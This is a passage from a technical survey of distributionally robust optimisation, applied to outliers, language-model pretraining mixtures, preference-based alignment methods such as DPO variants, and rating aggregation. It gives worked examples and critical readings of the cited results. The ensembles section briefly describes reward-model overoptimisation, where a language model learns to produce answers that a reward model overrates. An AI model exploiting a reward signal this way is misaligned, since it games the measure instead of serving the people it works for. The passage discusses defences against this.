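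In experiments by Hu and colleagues with linear classifiers and a KL ball of radius 0.5, ordinary robust training had a higher average error rate than ERM in all 12 comparisons, sometimes by very little. The largest difference was on a letter-recognition task, where the error rose from 17.5 to 28.0 per cent. With an unlimited model, robust training would have produced the same classifiers as ERM. Here it produced different ones, but they were less accurate, and Hu and colleagues suggest that outliers were the reason.

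Their remedy is to let the distribution change only through the shares of known categories, such as classes or the places where the data came from. For the chi-square divergence and a moderate radius r, the robust risk is then

R(θ) + √(2r)·(standard deviation of the category risks).

This penalty measures differences between categories instead of between individual emails, so an isolated wrong label has little effect. Training with this restriction gave a lower worst-case error over the category shares than ERM in 11 of the 12 comparisons. On the letters task, with the classes as categories, the worst-case error fell from 36.6 to 22.5 per cent, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3 to 19.3 per cent. Group DRO is the version with no limit on how far the shares can change.

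### Outliers and wrong labels

Without known groups, the modeller has to rely on the losses, and mislabelled examples often have high losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested this effect using a small network trained on 5,049 records to predict reoffending. Robust training was less accurate than ERM, and its accuracy fluctuated sharply between passes through the data. They then removed 1,000 records in five rounds, each time discarding the 200 with the highest loss under a newly trained ERM model. On the remaining records, robust training was accurate and stable. When they reversed 20 per cent of the remaining labels at random, robust training deteriorated again, while ERM hardly changed.

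The second test is the stronger evidence because the researchers knew the labels were wrong. The discarded records may have included correct but unusual cases as well as errors.

Distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO) discards the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses in each minibatch before computing the robust risk. Suppose that in a minibatch of 100 emails, 2 have wrong labels and a loss of 5 each, 8 are difficult and have a loss of 1.2 each, and the rest have a loss of 0.2 each. The average loss over the worst tenth is 1.96, and the two wrongly labelled emails account for just over half of it. If ε is 2 per cent, DORO drops those two emails, and the average loss over the worst tenth of the rest is 1.02, most of which comes from the difficult emails.

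The theory assumes that the training data are a mixture of a clean distribution and at most a fraction ε of arbitrary outliers. If the fourth moment of the loss is bounded under the clean distribution, the excess robust risk is of order ε^(3/4) for CVaR and ε^(1/4) for the chi-square ball. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these rates in general. Halving the fraction of outliers therefore reduces the bound by 41 per cent for CVaR but only 16 per cent for the chi-square ball.

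They also bound the risk of the worst group, but the bound is weak at realistic settings. For groups of at least 10 per cent and ε = 0.01, it is at least about 3.0σ, where σ is the limit on the root mean square loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality already gives a bound of 3.2σ for any such group, without any assumption about outliers.

The table gives accuracy on the predefined group where the model does worst. CivilComments is a set of online comments that the model classifies as toxic or not.

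| Method | Reoffending | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square ball | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square ball with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

DORO improved the result in every case, although several differences are within the confidence intervals. On CelebA, average accuracy was 95.0 per cent for ERM but 82.2 per cent for the chi-square ball with DORO. Zhai and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and the stage of training. They tried several ways of choosing without these labels and found none satisfactory, which is a serious limitation for a method meant to protect unknown groups.

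There is also no general way to tell an outlier from a member of a small group by its loss alone. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8 per cent of the dataset, so DORO with ε = 0.01 could discard the whole group. The best ε in the DORO tests on CelebA was 0.005.

Later work has criticised DORO's algorithm more than its aim. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that DORO has no formal convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. DORO's filter relies on the current model's losses, so it may discard the wrong examples when the model is poor. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds trimming to a smoother robust objective and proves a convergence result, provided that trimming removes the outliers' destabilising effect as the sample grows.

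### Pretraining on mixtures of text

Language models are a more promising case, because their losses do not fall to zero. Even a perfect model cannot be certain of the next word in most sentences, so a model of limited size has to trade accuracy on some kinds of text for accuracy on others.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) measured this trade-off with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A perplexity of 32 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A model trained on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses had a perplexity of 32 on such reviews. When news articles made up 90 per cent of the training text, perplexity on the reviews rose to 43.

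Oren and colleagues sorted sentences into topics automatically and applied CVaR to the topics, because a worst case over individual sentences would emphasise ungrammatical ones. They also subtracted from each topic's loss an estimate of the lowest achievable loss. For instance, if a model's loss is 4.1 on news and 3.8 on reviews, but the lowest possible losses are 4.0 and 3.0, the reviews have far more room for improvement despite their lower loss. The method reduced perplexity on Yelp reviews by 5.5 points, about half of the increase caused by including news articles in the training data, and by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

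In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose training data rather than to train the final model. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture of sources. They then trained a second model of the same size with group DRO, defining the loss on each source as the second model's loss minus the reference model's. They averaged the source weights over this run and used the result as the data mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained in the ordinary way. Training the two small models took 8 per cent of the computation needed for the large one.

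On The Pile, a collection of 22 text sources, the method raised the share of general web text from 11 to 61 per cent and cut the share of PubMed Central's biomedical articles from 11 to 0.5 per cent. Average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks rose by 6.5 points, and the model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. Perplexity improved on every source, including those whose share fell. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples and that very unpredictable text offers little to learn, so the model gains more from the sources in between.

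Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, because the creators of The Pile chose its proportions by rules of thumb. On another dataset with fewer sources, the first round of the method did about as well as equal proportions. A second round, which used the first round's weights for the reference model, matched proportions tuned on the test tasks. The weights also depend on the size of the small model. With 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the method favoured a different collection of web pages, which Xie and colleagues take as a sign that there may be several locally optimal mixtures.

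More recent work applies robust objectives in other settings where some losses are likely to stay high. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses group DRO to train language models on reasoning problems. Group DRO can give more weight to the kinds of problem a model still fails on, whereas a network that fits every example has no high-loss groups left to upweight.

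In *Private Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization under Distributional Uncertainty*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) combine φ-divergence DRO with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model. This limit conflicts with robust training, which may give a few examples large weights, but it should also make rare examples harder for a network to memorise. On imbalanced image datasets, their algorithms outperformed earlier private methods for minimax problems. This is evidence of better optimisation under privacy, but showing that the robust objective itself helps would require a comparison with private ERM.

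## Since 2024: robust objectives for learning from human preferences

Developers also train language models on human judgements of which answer is better. Raters often disagree, so even a perfect model of their preferences could not predict every judgement. Some recorded judgements are mistakes, and the model's users may want something different from what the raters wanted. Since 2024, several papers have applied DRO to these problems. They differ mainly in what they allow to vary: the dataset of judgements, the mix of groups of people, or the judgement on a given set of answers.

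### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, an answer a rater preferred and an answer the rater rejected. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, and the rater prefers another model's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source.

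The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has an unobserved reward r(x,y), and that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 1 gives a probability of 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change it.

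A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then minimise the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. In a second stage, they train the language model π to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model π_ref, by maximising

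E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. The best π for the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β·log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x.

The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it disappears from the difference. DPO therefore defines the margin

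m = β·( log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

and the loss ℓ = −log σ(m). Training usually starts from the reference model, where m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one gives a margin of 0.139 and a loss of 0.626. DPO minimises the average of this loss over the pairs. It is therefore a form of ERM, and a modeller can replace the average with a worst case.

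### Dr. DPO lowers the weight of high-loss pairs

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, wanted to protect DPO against wrong labels, where the dataset records the worse answer as the preferred one. Their method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average loss with

−β′·log( (1/n)·Σ exp(−ℓ_i/β′) ),

where β′ > 0 is a constant. They describe this as optimising against a worst case over a KL ball, but the formula does the opposite. Its gradient gives each pair a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ_i/β′), which falls as the loss rises.

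The reversal occurs because the paper's inner problem maximises the expected log-likelihood, which is minus the loss, and so selects the distribution with the lowest expected loss. In the paper's example, one pair has a loss of 0.1 and another, with a flipped label, has a loss of 1.0. Equal weighting would give each pair a weight of 1, but β′ = 0.1 gives the first a weight of about 2 and the second almost 0. This lowers the expected loss from 0.55 to 0.10, whereas weighting for the worst case would raise it to nearly 1. With the default β′ = 1, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58.

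Lowering these weights is a sensible response to label noise, and DORO discards high-loss examples for the same reason. But lowering them does not help a minority whose preferences the model fits badly, because their pairs also have high losses.

At β′ = 1 the objective simplifies to −log of the average of σ(m). Minimising it maximises the average probability that the model gives to the raters' choices, instead of the average log-probability, which limits the influence of any single pair. A pair with a margin of −4 affects the gradient about twice as much as a pair with a margin of 0 under DPO, but only about one fourteenth as much under Dr. DPO.

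The sign also affects the paper's guarantee. Wu, Xie and colleagues state that, for a distribution within a given KL divergence of the dataset, the expected loss is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. This cannot be true of every such distribution, because one of them is the dataset's own distribution, whose average loss is never below the Dr. DPO loss. In the two-pair example with β′ = 0.1, the average loss is 0.55 and the Dr. DPO loss is 0.17.

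They also interpret ordinary DPO as a form of DRO, because it maximises reward over models within KL divergence η of the reference model. They relate DPO's constant β to η by β = √(Var/(2η)), where Var is the variance of the reward under the reference model. For small η, this is the multiplier in the variance expansion. Here too the optimisation selects the most favourable distribution, not the least favourable one. In their experiments, the best β fell as they added more low-quality answers to the reference model's training data.

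Dr. DPO was tested on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, which was trained on Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with the two answers swapped in a random share of the pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly. One baseline, rDPO, corrects the loss for an assumed rate of label flips.

| Labels flipped in training | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
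|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6 | 64.4 | 66.2 |
| 20% | 61.3 | 62.5 | 64.2 |
| 40% | 55.2 | 57.1 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO did best even without added noise, which Wu, Xie and colleagues take as a sign that the original dataset contains wrong labels. They also asked GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. DPO's win rate fell from 54.4 per cent without added noise to 49.0 per cent with 40 per cent of labels flipped, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7 to 61.7 per cent. Robustness could explain a small decline but not a rise, so these win rates probably vary considerably for other reasons.

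Tests by other researchers were less favourable to Dr. DPO. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) found win rates of 29.4 per cent for Dr. DPO and 29.8 per cent for DPO without added noise. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, the rates were 29.1 per cent for Dr. DPO and 28.2 per cent for DPO. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) compared seven methods on preferences about the emotional tone of text. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, Dr. DPO came last in every setting. Its accuracy without any shift was 84.2 per cent, compared with 88.8 per cent for DPO.

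### Balls around the whole dataset

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, in which the model's users have different preferences from the raters. Its KLDPO method raises the weight of high-loss pairs by making each pair's weight proportional to exp((ℓ_i − ℓ̄)/τ), where ℓ̄ is the average loss. With τ = 1, the pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0 get weights of 0.58 and 1.42, the reverse of Dr. DPO's.

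KLDPO fixes τ instead of the radius, so it penalises divergence rather than limiting it. A small τ makes the weights very uneven. At τ = 0.005, which Xu and colleagues used for their larger models, a pair whose loss is 0.01 higher than another's gets 7.4 times the weight.

Their other method, WDPO, uses a Wasserstein ball. Since such a ball penalises steepness, they add to the average loss

ρ·√( (1/n)·Σ ‖∇_z ℓ(θ;z_i)‖² ),

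where the gradient measures how quickly the loss changes with the data point z. The justification is a theorem by Gao and colleagues, which says that the penalty approximates the Wasserstein worst case with an error of order 1/n when the radius shrinks like 1/√n. Covering a change in preferences requires a fixed radius, for which this theorem gives no such assurance.

For a simple class of models in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters, Xu and colleagues prove that the parameters learned by both methods approach their robust optimum at a rate of at least n^(−1/4). Their corresponding rate for DPO is n^(−1/2). Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes 16 times as much data with the robust methods, compared with 4 times as much with DPO. Xu and colleagues attribute the slower rate to difficulties in analysing the robust objectives and leave open whether a faster rate is possible.

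In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured fearful text, with a small weight on anger, and then evaluated it under preferences that gave anger more weight. DPO did best close to the training mixture but got worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust methods stayed stable. In the second, they trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on preferences from pairs of quality scores, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated it on five scores. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five, including three that were not used in training. The scores came from the reward model ArmoRM, not human raters.

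A third experiment tested LLaMA-3.1-8B on a public leaderboard of general abilities. With τ = 0.01, KLDPO scored 0.75 on following instructions and 0.22 on mathematics, compared with 0.62 and 0.03 for DPO. On multistep reasoning, KLDPO scored 0.36 and DPO 0.44. These tasks have fixed answers or rules, so they provide little evidence about robustness to changed preferences. The DPO baseline also looks weak, because when Jian and Yang trained the same model with plain DPO on different data, it scored 0.75 on following instructions and 0.20 on mathematics. KLDPO may therefore have mainly avoided damage that DPO training did in this setup.

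In Jian and Yang's emotion test, WDPO outperformed DPO with one model but not the other. When they changed the groups, prompts and preferences together, WDPO's average accuracy with Qwen2.5-0.5B was 84.2 per cent, compared with 82.6 per cent for DPO. With LLaMA-3.2-1B, WDPO averaged 86.7 per cent and DPO 87.4 per cent.

### Changing the mix of groups

Group DRO applies directly if the modeller knows which group of people each judgement came from. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh et al., 2024) computes a DPO loss for each group's preference pairs and minimises the largest.

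The effect of this depends on how the groups disagree. Suppose that, for a certain prompt, 80 per cent of raters always prefer answer A and the other 20 per cent always prefer answer B. If a model can set the margin freely, DPO on the pooled data sets it at log 4, or 1.39, in favour of A. The loss is then 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. A margin of zero minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, and both groups then have a loss of 0.69.

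A margin of zero means the model keeps the reference model's relative probabilities for A and B. Robust training stops the majority from determining which answer the model favours, but it does not find an answer that both groups like. It can do more when the groups disagree on different prompts, or when a model of limited size has to trade accuracy on one group's pairs for accuracy on another's.

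Ramesh and colleagues contrast their approach with one that puts group information into the prompt so that a single model can answer groups differently. The data may also not record which group each person belongs to. According to Xu and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) use an expectation–maximisation algorithm to estimate a separate reward function for each subpopulation, and then train a model to do well on the least satisfied subpopulation.

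### Changing the label of one pair

In DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues hold the prompts and answers fixed and let only the human judgements vary. They argue that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and answers, but will not make human judgement more consistent.

Take one pair, and suppose that seven out of ten raters preferred the first answer, so the estimated probability of that preference is q = 0.7. Let p be another possible value. With only two outcomes, the chi-square divergence is

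½·( (p−q)²/q + (p−q)²/(1−q) ) = (p−q)² / (2q(1−q)).

Limiting this to ρ lets the probability move by at most

√( 2ρq(1−q) )

in either direction. For q = 0.7 and ρ = 0.02 this is 0.092, so p can be as low as 0.61 or as high as 0.79.

Now let m be the model's margin in favour of the first answer. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) if a rater prefers the first answer and log(1 + e^m) if a rater prefers the second, and the difference between the two is exactly m. If m = 2, the worst case moves probability towards the second answer, so p falls to 0.61. The expected loss then rises from 0.727 to 0.910. In general, the worst case adds

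√( 2ρq(1−q) )·|m|

to the expected loss, unless p reaches 0 or 1 first. The loss takes two values that differ by |m|, with probabilities q and 1−q, so its variance is q(1−q)·m². The added loss is therefore √(2ρ·Var), which is the variance expansion for two outcomes.

Kim and colleagues derive the result more directly. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst p is at one end of the permitted range, and they substitute that value into the DPO loss. They omit the ½ from the chi-square divergence, so their formula contains √(ρq(1−q)), and a radius of 0.04 in their paper corresponds to 0.02 here. They describe the added loss as a penalty on confident predictions where the preference signal is weak. This penalty is the variance term, since √(q(1−q)) is the standard deviation of a single vote and |m| is the model's confidence.

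The penalty moves the best margin toward zero. Without it, the expected loss for q = 0.7 is lowest at m = 0.85, where the model's predicted preference is also 0.7. With ρ = 0.02, the best margin is 0.44, where the predicted preference is 0.61. If q is between about 0.40 and 0.60, the best margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from a pair on which the raters are nearly evenly split.

Kim and colleagues argue that their method, DPO-PRO, is less pessimistic than using a ball around the whole dataset, which can put weight on very unlikely prompts. This is correct for the chi-square divergence when both methods use the same radius ρ. DPO-PRO keeps the weights of prompts and answers fixed, so the divergence of the whole dataset is the average of the divergences for the individual pairs. Each of these is at most ρ, so the average is too. Every distribution that DPO-PRO considers therefore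 lies in the ball around the whole dataset, and its robust loss cannot be higher than the robust loss over that ball.

The method's main limitation is that it needs an estimate of q. Many datasets contain a single vote per pair, so q is 0 or 1, the permitted movement is zero and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. Even a few votes may not be enough. If the true probability is 0.7, three raters will all agree 37 per cent of the time, and the method then treats the pair as certain. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging more votes, querying a language model repeatedly or converting reward model scores into probabilities. For single votes, one can also replace 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range.

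### What DPO-PRO gains and loses

Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a small open model, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs. They treated a reward model's preference probabilities as the true ones and mixed flipped preferences into the training data. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which this reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred answer. The radii include the factor of ½.

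| Preferences flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.004 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.015 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| 60% | 21.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 |

They write that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on this measure, but at 30 per cent noise both baselines beat all three versions of DPO-PRO. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, DPO-PRO was behind both baselines at 0 and 30 per cent and ahead of both only at 60 per cent.

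The case with 60 per cent of preferences flipped is unusual because a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.42, so the training data favour the worse answer. A method that learns less from such data will do better, and the largest radius did best. The result therefore shows that DPO-PRO is cautious, but not that it can recover the right preference. The experiment also gives the method the exact mixed probability for each pair. Noise moves this probability towards one half, which increases the penalty, whereas a single wrong vote would not increase it.

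The other experiment uses a maternal health programme whose health workers can make only a limited number of calls each week. A language model turns an instruction such as "prioritise young and low-income mothers" into a reward function for allocating the calls. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 9,500 pairs of reward functions, and obtained preferences for each pair by querying GPT-4o-mini ten times. Without noise, the win rate was 55.0 per cent for DPO, 40.0 per cent for Dr. DPO and 35.3 per cent for DPO-PRO. When 30 per cent of preferences were flipped, the order reversed, and the win rate was 45.0 per cent for DPO, 54.8 per cent for Dr. DPO and 63.9 per cent for DPO-PRO.

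The drop on clean data is large, at almost 20 points. The gain under noise is harder to interpret, because flipping preferences should not improve DPO-PRO's own result by nearly 29 points. A second paper on the method, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025), reports that it performs similarly to an earlier system that repeatedly revises its own reward functions, at a much lower cost per use. All these DPO-PRO results come from the method's developers.

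### Uncertain rankings and total variation

Total variation avoids the problem with single votes because a ball of radius ρ lets the probability move by up to ρ, whatever q is. If the dataset records the first answer as preferred, the worst case adds ρ·m to the loss when m is positive and nothing when m is negative.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to rankings of several answers. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, in which the rater picks the best answer from the whole list, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If answer j has score g_j, which DPO defines as β times its log-probability ratio, the probability of picking it is exp(g_j) divided by the sum of exp(g) over the answers not yet picked. With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

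The robust loss for a list is

(1−ρ)·(loss of the recorded ranking) + ρ·(loss of the worst ranking).

A list of K answers has K! possible rankings, but finding the worst one only requires sorting. The scores of the chosen answers have the same total in every ranking, so only the sums over the remaining answers matter. These sums are largest when the low-scoring answers are chosen first, so the worst ranking runs from the lowest score to the highest. For three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0, recorded in that order, the loss is 0.72. The reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72, so with ρ = 0.05 the robust loss is 0.87.

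Wu, Qian and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt. They corrupted the training rankings either by swapping the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores or by moving a lower-ranked answer to the top. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to measure agreement with clean test rankings. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

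| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Listwise, ρ = 0 | Listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Listwise, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Close answers swapped in all lists | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong top answer in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong top answer in all lists | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

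Most of the improvement over DPO comes from using whole rankings rather than the robust term. The smaller radius lowers performance by 0.015 on clean data and raises it by between 0.005 and 0.043 on corrupted data. The larger radius performs worse than no robust term in every row. KLDPO helps with small errors but not when every list has a wrong top answer, as expected of a method that gives more weight to high-loss pairs.

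In a second experiment, the model generated its own answers during training and a reward model ranked them. For Qwen3-8B trained with four answers per prompt, GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to the dataset's preferred answer on 23.8 per cent of prompts for ρ = 0 and 28.9 per cent for ρ = 0.05, compared with 24.6 per cent for the untrained reference model. This work is a preprint, and its results come only from its authors' own tests.

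Some older evidence on pairs is less encouraging. When the margin is positive, the total-variation loss equals the loss of conservative DPO, an earlier method that treats a fraction ρ of the labels as flipped. In noise tests by Wu, Xie and colleagues, conservative DPO ranked 63.5 per cent of test pairs correctly without added noise, compared with 63.6 per cent for DPO. With 40 per cent of labels flipped, conservative DPO ranked 55.3 per cent correctly and DPO 55.2 per cent.

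### Groups, prompts and labels together

Jian and Yang combine several kinds of uncertainty in TPO, also a preprint tested only by its authors. The ambiguity set has a separate radius for each kind:

- The mix of groups can move away from the training proportions by a limited total variation.
- Within each group, the numerical representation of a prompt can move a limited distance, as in a Wasserstein ball.
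- For each pair, a fraction ρ of the label's probability can move to the other answer.

The last part gives the same pairwise loss as the total-variation method above. Jian and Yang point out that it also limits the best margin. Under DPO, a larger margin on a pair with a single vote lowers the loss, however large the margin already is. With ρ = 0.05 the best margin is log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and it is zero when ρ is ½ or more.

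Each training step first searches for the change to each prompt's representation that maximises the loss minus a penalty for the distance moved. It then raises the weights of groups with high losses, as in group DRO, and updates the model. For models with log-linear probabilities, the upper bound on the parameter error shrinks as n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group.

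The main experiment again uses the emotional tone of text. Jian and Yang used automatic clustering to divide the examples into six groups, then changed the group proportions, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms and altered the preferences. The table gives the percentage of pairs that Qwen2.5-0.5B ranked correctly.

| Method | No shift, average | No shift, worst group | All shifts, average | All shifts, worst group |
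|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, all three | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

TPO did not reduce performance when there was no shift, and it had the highest average accuracy in every setting with LLaMA-3.2-1B. For Qwen, changing the prompts alone accounts for almost all of the worst-group improvement under the combined shift. The groups-only version did slightly worse than DPO there. Jian and Yang describe the method of Ramesh and colleagues as a special case of this version, but the result is a weak test of that method's purpose because the groups here are clusters of similar texts, not groups of people who want different things.

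They also flipped labels in the training data. When they chose the pairs at random, rDPO, which is designed for random flips, did best. When they flipped the pairs with the clearest preferences, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at higher ones.

On the leaderboard of general abilities, most of TPO's scores were within about a point of DPO's. The largest gains were in following instructions, where LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 75.4 to 79.6 per cent with a label radius of 0.005. With the radius set to zero, it still reached 77.6 per cent, so about half of the gain came from other parts of the method.

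## Aggregating ratings and reward models with a penalty for disagreement

Disagreement also matters after training, when a developer has to choose which of several answers to a prompt to show. Developers usually choose the answer with the highest average rating, but an answer that four people rate 7, 7, 7 and 7 has the same average as one they rate 10, 10, 4 and 4.

A worst case over the raters' weights separates the two. Because high ratings are good, the worst distribution now gives more weight to low values, and the variance expansion changes sign. Over a chi-square ball of fixed radius r, the worst-case mean is

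mean − √(2r)·(standard deviation),

provided that no rating lies more than 1/√(2r) standard deviations above the mean. At r = 0.125 the penalty is half a standard deviation. The second answer has a standard deviation of 3, so its worst-case mean is 5.5, while the first answer stays at 7.

### Ensembles and the worst-off group

Penalties for disagreement were first used to correct errors in reward models. A language model trained to maximise one reward model's score may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same preferences from different random starting points. Using a larger reward model in place of human judgement, they compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.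 The last two greatly reduced this problem when used to pick the best of many answers. In reinforcement learning, they worked best with a small KL penalty.

The spread within such an ensemble reveals errors on which the models differ, but not a mistake that they all learned from the same data.

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues instead take the worst case over groups of people, which is group DRO applied to rewards. They prove that a single reward function cannot represent sufficiently diverse preferences. If answer A gives one group an average reward of 9 and a second group 3, while answer B gives both groups 5, the method chooses B, however small the second group is.

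### DARC's confidence bound

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, bring these ideas together in a rule for choosing among K candidate answers without retraining the model. Their first argument concerns estimation. Suppose n people rate each candidate on a scale from a to b, and let μ̂ and σ̂ be the mean and standard deviation of a candidate's ratings. With probability at least 1−δ, the true mean μ of every candidate satisfies

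μ ≥ μ̂ − c·σ̂·√(log(K/δ)/n) − c·(b−a)·log(K/δ)/n,

where c is a constant. This is the empirical Bernstein bound applied to all the candidates at once. It allows the same people to rate every candidate, as long as the ratings of any one candidate are independent.

The last term is the same for all candidates, so choosing the highest lower limit means choosing the highest μ̂ − λσ̂ for some λ. With five candidates, five raters, a scale from 0 to 10 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give a λ of 1.46 and a last term of 30.9 points, about three times the length of the scale. Bringing that term below one point takes about 125 raters. The bound therefore supports the form of the rule but guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are loose and recommend tuning λ on separate data.

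Zou and colleagues' second argument uses the chi-square ball. They omit the ½ from the divergence, so a radius of ρ in their paper is ρ/2 here, and their penalty is √ρ standard deviations. If the radius is of order log(K/δ)/n, this penalty matches the main term of the confidence bound. When the formula is not exact, it understates the worst-case mean. By their own condition, this happens when some ratings are far above the mean, because those ratings would need negative weights, but the paper's example is ratings far below the mean.

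### Limiting the divergence or charging for it

DARC's main rule uses neither of these formulas. It ranks answers by the entropic value

V = −(1/β)·log E[exp(−βR)],

where R is the rating of a random person and β > 0 sets the degree of caution. This equals the smallest value, over all distributions Q, of

E_Q[R] + (1/β)·KL(Q‖P),

where P is the distribution of the ratings. Instead of limiting how far Q can move from P, the formula charges 1/β for each unit of divergence. The minimising Q gives each rating a weight proportional to exp(−βR).

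For small β, the entropic value is approximately the mean minus β/2 times the variance, the same form that Gotoh and colleagues obtained for losses. To see why penalising divergence leads to the variance while limiting it leads to the standard deviation, suppose a distribution lowers a rating's weight by a fraction t for each standard deviation σ the rating lies above the mean, and raises it by the same fraction for each one below. This lowers the mean by tσ. The distribution's chi-square divergence is t²/2, and its KL divergence is nearly the same for small t.

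- With a limit of r, the worst distribution uses the whole allowance, so t = √(2r) whatever the ratings are. The mean falls by √(2r)·σ.
- With a charge, moving further is worthwhile only while the fall in the mean exceeds the extra cost. The sum −tσ + t²/(2β) is lowest at t = βσ, where it equals −βσ²/2.

The second factor of σ comes from the shift t, which is proportional to σ under a penalty, and not from the choice between KL and chi-square.

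One of the paper's examples shows how inaccurate the variance approximation can be. A user asks whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, is a violation against the American people. The reward model's highest-scoring answer argues against the agency, and five people rated it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC chose an answer that explains the agency's legal position, which they rated 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The mean ratings are 5.0 and 7.2 (the paper prints 7.6 for the second). With β = 1, the entropic values are 2.54 and 6.91. The variance approximation gives 6.92 for the second answer but only 1.6 for the first, whose ratings are too spread out for the approximation to be accurate. The worst-case distribution for the first answer puts 93 per cent of the weight on the person who rated it 1.

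The entropic value is never below the lowest rating, and with five raters and β = 1 it is at most log 5 ≈ 1.61 above that rating. At this setting, one very low rating therefore almost determines an answer's value.

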